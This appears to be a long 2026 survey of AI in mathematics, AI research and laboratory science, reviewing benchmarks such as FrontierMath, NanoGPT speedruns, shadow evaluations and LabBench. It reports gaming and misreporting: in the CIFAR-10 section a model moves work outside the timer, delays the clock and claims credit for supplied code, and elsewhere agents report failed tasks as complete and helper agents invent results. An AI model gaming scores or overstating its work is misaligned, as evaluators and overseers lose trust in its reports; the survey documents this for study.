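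An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, according to Vassilevska Williams, and she and Alman, both specialists, simplified and strengthened it before it came out. Having specialists rework a proof is the more traditional way to check it, with the advantage that at least two people then understand the argument.

The same month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that another such assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis is that, for logic puzzles in which each condition involves three yes-or-no variables, the time needed to solve the hardest ones grows exponentially with the number of variables. The puzzles could still be hard if the hypothesis is false, because the time could still grow faster than any fixed power of the number of variables.

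### FrontierMath after the open problems

Until 2026, most evidence about AI in advanced mathematics came from benchmarks such as Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Its hardest set, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that could take a specialist days or weeks. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, so a program can check the AI's answer.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 98% on Tier 4 is good evidence that the model can do long, specialised calculations in many parts of mathematics, but the test can no longer measure much improvement. Tier 4 was also never a full test of research, because somebody had already solved each problem and knew that it had a neat answer, and a model can get the right answer without being able to prove it.

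Open problems avoid these limits, but a list of solved ones leaves out the failed attempts. Some famous problems might also suit AI better than others, and the companies might have solved those. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that this objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it for decades as the problem to watch. His point about the choice of problem is fair, but it doesn't show how often a model would succeed on the ordinary questions that most mathematicians spend their time on, or how well it would do without someone like Alpöge.

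### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they said AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because the real goal is understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it.

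Tao had given part of the reasoning in a March interview, which Williams quotes. Mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics, or a new link between seemingly unrelated subjects. For most of history, anyone who solved such a problem also understood the solution and could teach it to others, so the number of famous problems solved was a reasonable measure of progress. An AI can produce a proof that nobody understands, and then the measure is much less useful.

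OpenAI has since conceded part of this. Its October announcement describes the new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which experts have to turn into scientific understanding. The company asked outside specialists to organise that work as "shepherds", as Gross's committee did for Yang–Mills. The committee then faced criticism for holding back the proof during checking, and on 25 November it released everything it still had, marked as unassessed.

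Another reply is that understanding can come after a proof. The Lean and Mathlib volunteers expect mathematicians to find and explain new ideas in Alpöge's proof, and AI has already made that job easier. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the 17 million lines as about 76,000. Rubinstein confirmed that the short version proves the same theorems.

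A human-readable account is taking longer. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide to the proof, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it fully proves. So mathematicians were certain that the theorem was true before any of them could fully explain why. The medallists' complaint therefore applies to this proof, though it may soon stop applying.

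Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, is more struck by AI's ability than worried about the definition of mathematics. He expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. That may well be right for finding proofs, but it is too broad a claim for mathematics as a whole. Even for this proof, a mathematician with years of preparation chose the direction.

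### What remains of the mathematician's work

People posed all the famous problems that AI settled in 2026, some of them many decades ago. Good problems are difficult to invent because they have to require new ideas and be connected enough to other questions that the answer matters. There is little evidence so far that AI can invent such problems. The nearest case is probably Claude's summer attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, where it recognised that a by-product of a failed proof was worth publishing. That is useful in a researcher, but it is much less than posing a problem that mathematicians work on for a century.

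There is similarly little evidence on whether AI can build theories. Mathematicians often spend years finding the definitions that make a subject simple, and no verifier can check whether they have succeeded. Alpöge's proof may contain the beginnings of such a theory, but Williams notes that it is still too long and rough for anyone to know.

Mathematicians also take responsibility for their results. David Holmes co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026. He told Quanta Magazine that an author used to be someone who had the idea, wrote the text, could answer questions about it and would be embarrassed by a mistake. An AI model can do the first two. The declaration reserves credit and responsibility for humans. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers disagrees in at least one case. Although the disproof of the unit distance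 conjecture used substantial human mathematics, he thinks no person should get credit for the solution itself.

AI companies assign authorship differently. OpenAI signs papers as a company, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. About half of new mathematics papers overall now disclose some contribution from AI, and the true share is probably higher, because some authors hide it. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

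## Can AI do AI research?

AI research combines software engineering and science. Researchers choose a question, design experiments, write code, train models and work out what the results mean. In 2026, AI agents could do most of the coding and experimenting, and they beat strong human results on several tasks that had a clear scoring method. They did much worse when they also had to decide what would count as a good result.

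AI companies have a special reason to automate AI research. An AI that does it could help build a better AI, which could then do the research even better, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that many forecasts of explosive AI progress depend on this automation. But most of the evidence comes from tasks in which an agent only has to improve a fixed metric.

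### Research with a score

In 2024, METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering problems that are scored automatically. METR gave human experts and AI agents the same amounts of time, and the experts gained more from having longer. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

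The best agents now keep improving their results for days. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 leading models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Training adjusts the model's 124 million internal numbers, or weights, in a series of steps. Contestants can change the optimizer, the method for adjusting the weights, and try to reach a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text in the fewest steps.

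Prime Intellect started the agents on a recipe that needs 3,290 steps. The best human entry needs 2,600. The company scored each model by how much of this gap it closed:

(3,290 − steps needed) / (3,290 − 2,600)

Each agent had eight powerful graphics processors but no internet access or human help. It had information that a better recipe existed, but not what was in it.

| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours | Steps needed in best result | Share of gap closed | Length of run |
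|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (with Prime Intellect's scaffold) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

These are the models' best runs. Prime Intellect usually made at least three attempts with each model and continued the best one after a day if it looked promising, so a typical run would do worse. The runs also differ in length, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when the company compared models after equal time or an equal number of experiments. Fable 5 made half of its improvement on the first day and the rest over the following week, whereas the agents on RE-Bench soon ran out of useful things to try.

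Fable 5 did not match the human record. The comparison is demanding because the record comes from a public contest in which people can build on one another's entries, while Fable 5 worked alone for nine days. However, Fable 5 had learned much of the published research on optimizers during training.

### What separated the strong models from the weak ones

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes all resembled published ones, such as limiting the size of each adjustment or averaging the weights near the end of training. Nearly every model proposed the same ideas, but they differed in how well they tested them.

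Results in this contest are noisy. Training the same recipe twice from different random starting points gives slightly different results, so a real improvement can look like a failure in a single run. Weaker models often gave up on an idea after one bad result, or after a crash caused by their own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments. They also retried ideas they had rejected, because a change that did nothing in the old recipe might help in the new one. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

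Prime Intellect's instructions slightly overstated the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on the stated figure, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. The best models therefore showed some of a researcher's judgement, which includes checking someone else's numbers and deciding which weak results deserve another try. However, Prime Intellect had chosen the problem, and the models could see from their score after each experiment whether they were getting closer.

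Better models also help people more on such tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours using the older Opus 4.6.

When agents can read other people's entries, they may simply improve on those. Kirgis and colleagues list a May 2026 experiment by Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline on a NanoGPT speedrun. But the company found that agents in its earlier experiments struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they focused too much on existing entries, so it cut off internet access in the later runs.

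### A new record, and a lot of cheating

A similar contest uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Contestants train a network to label 94% of them correctly, as fast as possible on a single graphics processor. In 2026, when the record was 1.98 seconds, researchers gave Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each.

Fable 5 cut the time by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds. It did this mainly by training first on photographs shrunk to 24 pixels wide, then at 28 pixels, and finally at the full 32. This method needs slightly more training, but small images are so much quicker to process that the total time still fell. People had used the technique for years in contests with larger photographs, but no public entry for CIFAR-10 had included it. Plenty of human research also applies a known method to a problem where nobody has tried it.

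The other two models could not improve on the record. When the researchers gave them an older recipe, both made it about 23% faster, mostly by shortening the training. They were largely removing extra training that the researchers had added so that the recipe would reliably reach 94%. Opus 4.8 included the shrinking trick in a list of ideas, but it mistakenly treated the trick as already part of a known version of the recipe and never tested it.

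All three models tried to game the timing, and Fable 5 did it most. Its best run was 22% faster than the record by the test's clock, but only 7.6% faster after people audited the code and removed the tricks. Fable 5 had moved some of the work to a stage that the clock did not cover. It also made the program wait 60 seconds before the clock started, so that the chip would cool down and run slightly faster. In other runs, it repeatedly submitted copies of the same solution to increase its chance of getting a faster machine.

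Fable 5 often began doing this after it reported that its work was complete and the scaffold automatically prompted it to continue. It called other speedups "genuine" in its notes, which suggests that it could tell them apart from the tricks. In one final report, it also took credit for parts of the recipe that the researchers had supplied.

Prime Intellect found no cheating in hundreds of hourly checks of its speedrun. Its rules were stricter, partly because agents in earlier runs had exploited the statistical test. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from starting points it couldn't change, and a program it couldn't edit then checked the average. A score can replace a human supervisor only if people have first made cheating hard. That takes considerable effort even for a program that runs for two seconds, and would take far more for a project such as training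 a leading model from start to finish.

### From training recipes to research methods

Agents have also improved research methods when their results could be scored. In an Anthropic project in April 2026, several agents worked on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from the judgements of a weaker one. Researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The score measured how well the strong model performed afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues record that the agents did better than a limited human baseline. The result shows that agents can contribute to safety research when someone has defined a way to score the results, but a better score alone doesn't show whether the agents had a new idea or tuned an old one.

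In July, the company Weco reported that its system AIDE² had improved the tools and instructions of an automated research agent. The system tested each change on separate benchmarks and kept the changes that raised the score. Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar without a score. They asked Fable 5 to read the logs of earlier failures and improve the scaffold for their own experiments. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to fix the main problems.

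### AI-written papers in peer review

Open-ended research has no score to improve, so some developers have submitted AI-written papers to scientific conferences. In 2025, three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI, went through blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One did well enough to be accepted, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The same year, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

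Acceptance is weak evidence of good research, however, because conference reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues write that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the ones that are accepted.

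### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues, whose core team is mostly at Princeton University, developed another method, which they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a good paper that is not yet public. The original paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

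For their first test, published in August 2026, the researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The first, by David Africa and others, is about whether the personality traits of a language model can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights directly. The second, by Viet Nguyen and others, is about models that make predictions from tables of data, for example in medicine or finance. If new data differ from the data a model started with, its predictions can get worse without warning. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when changes in the data are harmless.

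The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for graphics processors, a computer of its own and full access to the web. Each could also start helper agents and have several AI tools review its drafts. The human authors wrote the questions without hinting at a solution and helped decide how much computing power each question would need.

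During the runs, people fixed a fault in the scaffold, extended the five-day deadline by a day and asked the agents to make their papers more readable. They did not help with the research.

The authors reviewed both papers and rejected them. On a scale from 1 to 6, Africa gave the paper on personality traits a 2 and Nguyen gave the paper on tables a 1. Africa found the choice of experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Nguyen objected that the agent had tried only a few warning signals inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. Both reviewers thought the papers were badly written.

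But the agents had done all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the researchers' question about this in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Both human authors said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. They also found a few minor results interesting. For example, earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. One agent found that copying only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

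### How the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs. The most basic was poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. The agents tested promising ideas on small data sets, often hand-picked or synthetic, and dropped any that failed these weak tests. They then presented the negative results as important findings.

The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Its reviews raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents typically added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in the reviews, because developers could use a reliable AI judge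 of research to train better agents. But since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

The agents were also poor at starting again. The one working on tables tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it spent them on a paper arguing that the task was impossible. The instructions required it to submit a paper, and a human researcher might have done the same under that rule, but the agent had plenty of time to look for a seventh approach.

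This was partly because the agents didn't use all the resources they had. The agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents could check their remaining time and money at any moment, but each finished with more than half of its model credits unspent.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions as the days went on. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a limit of nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. A better scaffold could probably enforce a page limit, but it is harder to see how it could detect that an experiment is too weak to settle the question.

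Unlike in the CIFAR-10 contest, the agents did not cheat. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and one overturned its own main result by running a fair comparison with a rival method. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time.

### Would a better model have passed?

The researchers repeated the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, in case OpenClaw had held the agents back. The new agent found a data set with real changes over time or circumstances, an improvement on artificial ones. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. Unlike the earlier agents, it spent its money too quickly, using the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

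This makes it less likely that the scaffold explains the failures, but it is weak evidence about stronger models. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 closed 36% and 39% of the gap, while Fable 5 closed 82%. The strongest models there were also better at returning to ideas they had rejected, which the agents in the shadow evaluations rarely did. Newer models may therefore do better on open-ended questions too, though the improvement could be smaller than in the speedrun, where the agent gets a score after every experiment.

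Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. They plan to use Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a larger set of papers. Other evidence on recent models is mixed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR describe abilities relevant to AI research as rising fast and becoming harder to measure. But when Hong and colleagues graded newer models on Epoch AI's own work in November, every piece the models produced would still have needed revision.

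Two papers are also a very small sample, and both graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may have preferred their own approach to the question, too. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias. Bias among the graders probably doesn't explain scores as low as 1 and 2, particularly as the AI reviewers also rejected the drafts. The small sample is a more serious limit, because the agents might do better on less ambitious questions. It is also unclear how much AI companies depend on open-ended research, rather than on steadily improving a metric, which agents already do well.

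### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that does clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still chooses the task and judges the result, which are the parts of research that the agents in the shadow evaluations did worst.

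OpenAI's records of what its agents do fit this definition. In January, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were also monitoring training runs and giving a lot more help with technical problems, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output. Researchers now ask one another for help less often. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell so far that one team stopped.

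By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains that an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this amounts to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, which is possible because a person can run several agents at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher by October.

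This does not mean that each researcher had the equivalent of nearly six assistants, because an agent that spends eight hours on a mistake counts as much as one that solves the problem. OpenAI also counts everybody in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Experiments per person also reached a record in August, but the company had far more computing power than in 2025, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

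### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI published success rates in a second report on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The rates vary widely with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved code for running finished models and delivering their answers to users. This is surprisingly low given the large software projects that agents completed in 2026, possibly because such code has to work within a large, changing system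 and use expensive chips efficiently, so passing tests may not be enough.

A rate of 25% doesn't mean that agents failed at the other 75%, as a summary of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts it, because some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so their figures can't be combined.

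### What the success rates leave out

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify each task as a success or a failure, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The company grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, because nobody had timed a person doing the same work.

That last choice matters most for open-ended research. An agent that repairs a broken program soon gets a clear result, but it can take weeks to learn whether an experiment was worth doing. The rates therefore probably describe the work that is easier to check. They also cover only the tasks researchers chose to give to agents, and a completed task counts as a success even if the result didn't help the project.

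The trend also depends on which tasks researchers delegate, and OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The success rate would rise even with the same model if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, and it would understate the models' improvement if they trusted better models with harder work. Grouping tasks by length removes only some of this effect, because two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

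Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. The estimate gives more weight to tasks that take people longer and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It suggests the same trend as OpenAI's figures, but the two percentages measure different things and are not comparable.

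### Who has the ideas?

OpenAI's researchers find agents useful. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. These amounts have risen recently, partly because researchers moved to more expensive models. The company also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power. Nobody had to make that trade, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of how much the agents produce.

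In interviews for the same report, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped produce key insights into pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of the agents at coming up with ideas.

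OpenAI's staff were describing their own company's product, and "helped" could mean anything from suggesting the insight to running the experiments that confirmed it. If agents did supply some of the insight, they contributed ideas to one of the world's strongest models, which is more than they did in the speedruns or the shadow evaluations.

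## Can AI do natural and social science?

In the natural and social sciences, AI systems can now design some studies, do much of the computing and write reviews that former journal editors prefer to those of human experts. They are weaker at choosing which question or experiment to pursue and at interpreting messy laboratory results. Claims about cells or voters also have to agree with real-world evidence, which can take years to collect.

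### Questions and designs in political science

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested whether models can think of a good study. Its benchmark, SnyderBench, is named after James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's former adviser. Hall and Myers asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. They gave the models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples. Each model made 15 attempts, which produced more than 260 usable proposals in total.

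Graders then compared each AI proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. The graders were AI models and doctoral students in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about something important if nobody knew the answers yet.

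GPT-4 won only 9% of the comparisons on design. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not. Such states usually differ in other ways too, so this method can't isolate the policy's effect. The 2026 models look for natural experiments, events that separate similar people or places almost by chance, such as an election that one party barely wins. Nearly all of these models beat Snyder's papers in the design comparisons.

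Proposing a study is easier than completing one, however. Snyder had to find the data and get a result, whereas a model's natural experiment might have too few cases or need records that nobody kept. Many of his papers are also decades old, and political scientists now expect stronger evidence of cause and effect. The new models can clearly propose convincing designs, but somebody would have to carry them out to learn how many work.

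The same models mostly failed to propose better questions than Snyder's. Hall and Myers suggest that the models may lack a sense of what matters in political science, or that the quality of a question may be too vague a goal for anyone to pursue. The doctoral students did not consistently agree on which questions were better. But if they had chosen at random, the models would have won about half the time, so at least some of the students probably shared a preference. Snyder's questions also had an advantage, because a question from a highly cited paper can seem important just because other researchers have since spent years on it.

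### Choosing the next experiment

Laboratory scientists face a narrower version of the same choice every few days or weeks, when a result comes in and they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) turns 20 such decisions from real drug and genetics research into tasks. The agent gets the records the lab had at the time and must commit to the next step. Graders check the answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the lab decided.

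GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The five agents tested met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one task, a compound triggers an unusually strong signal in a pathway called NF-κB before killing cells. The signal might cause the deaths or merely accompany them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second. When the researchers added a hint to put the experiment "that could tell a cause from a bystander" first, Astra did so, and its score rose from 4 criteria out of 20 to 15. Similar one-sentence hints reversed Astra's central decision in all five cases where the researchers tried them.

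Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the biological knowledge but don't reliably use it. That seems right, although whoever wrote the hints already knew the answer, and knowing which evidence to look at is a large part of a biologist's skill. The criteria also reflect one lab's decisions. Another competent lab might have decided differently, so an expert might not score 100%. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, sells data for training models on such decisions.

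### Computation and analysis

Once a scientist has chosen the question, the data and the method, much of the remaining work happens on a computer. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 97 such tasks from chemistry, materials science and biology. In one, the agent gets 18 microscope images of a wound closing in a layer of cells. It must measure the open area in each image, calculate how fast the cells moved, test whether treated and untreated cells differ, and deliver the code, tables, graphs and a report.

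A task counts as passed only if every part of the delivered work is right. The two best systems, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, passed 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%). But Sol's average score was 87.9 out of 100, so it usually did most of the work but got something wrong or left something out. The agents often failed to notice this. In the runs that used Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, 75.5% of the failed attempts ended with a message worded as if the task were complete.

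| Field | Tasks | Highest average score | Highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 91.7 | 60% |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 93.7 | 38% |
| Life science | 10 | 76.8 | 20% |
| Materials characterization | 22 | 88.1 | 9% |
| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 87.6 | 4% |
| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 94.9 | 0% |

The lowest pass rates may partly reflect the grading. In the bottom three fields, between 85% and 97% of failed submissions had lost marks on criteria judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry. Sol judged each of these criteria three times, and a submission needed an average of 99.9 to pass, so losing one point in one round was enough to fail. Strict marking explains an average of 94.9 with no passes better than bad science does. Su and colleagues also did not have scientists attempt the tasks, and few human reports would get full marks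 from such a judge.

Terminal-Bench-Science tests AI agents on 70 tasks from researchers' own work and uses programs to grade the results. In one task, the agent uses satellite images to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained. The Terminal-Bench team, led by researchers at Stanford University, received 920 proposals and rejected those that the leading models could already solve, along with others. When the benchmark opened in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 30%. Because the team excluded tasks that models could already solve, the score understates the share of ordinary scientific computing that the model could do.

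Newer models soon scored higher. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, at 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, at 63.3%. Astra did best in mathematics (80%) and worst in the physical and life sciences (59% and 60%). GPT-5.6 Sol, which tied for first place on *FrontierChallenge*, scored only 22.4% on *Terminal-Bench-Science*, so the newest models would probably pass many more *FrontierChallenge* tasks too.

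Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) describes a paper in which Serafin Grundl compared code and write-ups by human economists with those of three AI models. Grundl concludes that agents will let economists do empirical research on a larger scale. In one part of the study, AI models ranked the submissions. Two of the three judges had also competed, so a preference for their own work could have affected the rankings.

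Agents can also search more data than people have time for. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described agents looking for clues about brain diseases in data from millions of brain cells. People had done the experiments that produced the data, and the agents' findings were leads for further experiments.

### Reading a real laboratory

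OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced BioBasicsBench, which tests whether models can cope with data from wet labs, where people work with liquids, chemicals and living samples. These data are less tidy than the files in most benchmarks. The 100 tasks use raw images and instrument readings from real experiments, including failed and ambiguous ones, which researchers rarely show in published papers.

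GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%, according to Sina's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). Astra made some mistakes that a careful technician would avoid. When counting bacterial colonies on a plate, it missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. In another task, it correctly saw two patterns in a set of DNA tests but mixed up which was which and picked the wrong colony, an error that in a real lab might have led someone to spend weeks growing the wrong bacteria.

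Sina also reports on AI Scientists' Last Exam, which tested models on running experiments by connecting seven of them to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore. A model proposed a recipe, machines mixed and measured it, and the model used the result to propose the next one. Most tasks allowed only 12 rounds. In one type of task, the model had to match a colour by mixing ingredients. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney and 15 in Singapore met the strict target. With eight ingredients, none of 54 runs did.

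Models did far better when a simulation replaced the machines. GPT-5.5 scored 90.7 in simulation and 16.5 in the laboratory. Real measurements are noisy, and equipment can change without warning. To test how models handle such changes, the researchers secretly made the machines dispense the wrong amounts partway through 20 runs. The models got back to the target in 12 of them. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed. But it kept mixing old and new data in its calculations until the last round. Kimi, a Chinese model, dismissed the same kind of discrepancy as noise and never recovered.

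The researchers chose these simple experiments because they are cheap and quick to repeat. The success rates look low because the targets are strict, and people might also miss many of them in 12 attempts. The gap between simulation and reality is more informative, because it means that a high score in simulation is weak evidence of how well a model will handle real equipment.

### Reviewing papers

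Before a journal publishes a study, it usually asks other experts to write reports on what is wrong with it. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared such reports with ones Claude wrote. They used unusually good human reports, by experts who were paid generously and whose work editors and authors had rated highly. Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026) puts the sample at 124 papers.

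The main judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared the reports without being told who wrote them. It ranked the AI report higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect judged. Three former editors of well-known journals also made 30 blind choices and picked the AI report 26 times.

The editors' choices matter more than their small number suggests, because AI can judge very differently from people. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) asked economists to rank AI reports on their own papers, 44 in all. Those who remembered the report from their journal usually ranked it above all the AI reports and never put it last. Three AI judges almost always put it last. The economists knew which report came from the journal, and may have valued it partly because it helped get them published. Even so, the disagreement is sharp enough that GPT-5.5's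 verdict would be weak evidence without the editors' choices.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were by AI rated them higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria. Pacchiardi and Zhang (2026) compared numerical ratings of social science papers and found that on several criteria the best models agreed with paid experts almost as well as the experts agreed with one another.

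The Harvard study tested how useful the reports were, and EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) notes that it did not test decisions about what to publish. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI can do a reviewer's job of improving papers, but argues that an accountable editor, with reviewers the editor trusts, should still decide what to publish. A report with one invented objection can still help an author, who knows the paper well enough to ignore it, but an editor deciding whether to accept the paper may not notice that the objection is invented.

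### Results from the laboratory

Several AI proposals have worked in real experiments. In late 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio asked GPT-5 to improve a standard method of copying DNA inside bacteria. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) explains that the model suggested changes, scientists tried them, and the model used the results to suggest more. The final method was 79 times as efficient as the original. The model chose the changes without human guidance, but people set up and ran every experiment, and OpenAI says the gain is specific to its setup.

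In a later project with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, robots did most of the handling. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 recipes for making a protein without living cells, and after six rounds had cut the cost to about 40% below the previous best. The Decoder points out that this saving applies to one protein. When the researchers tried twelve others, a common test detected only six of them. People still had to improve the procedures and prepare the chemicals.

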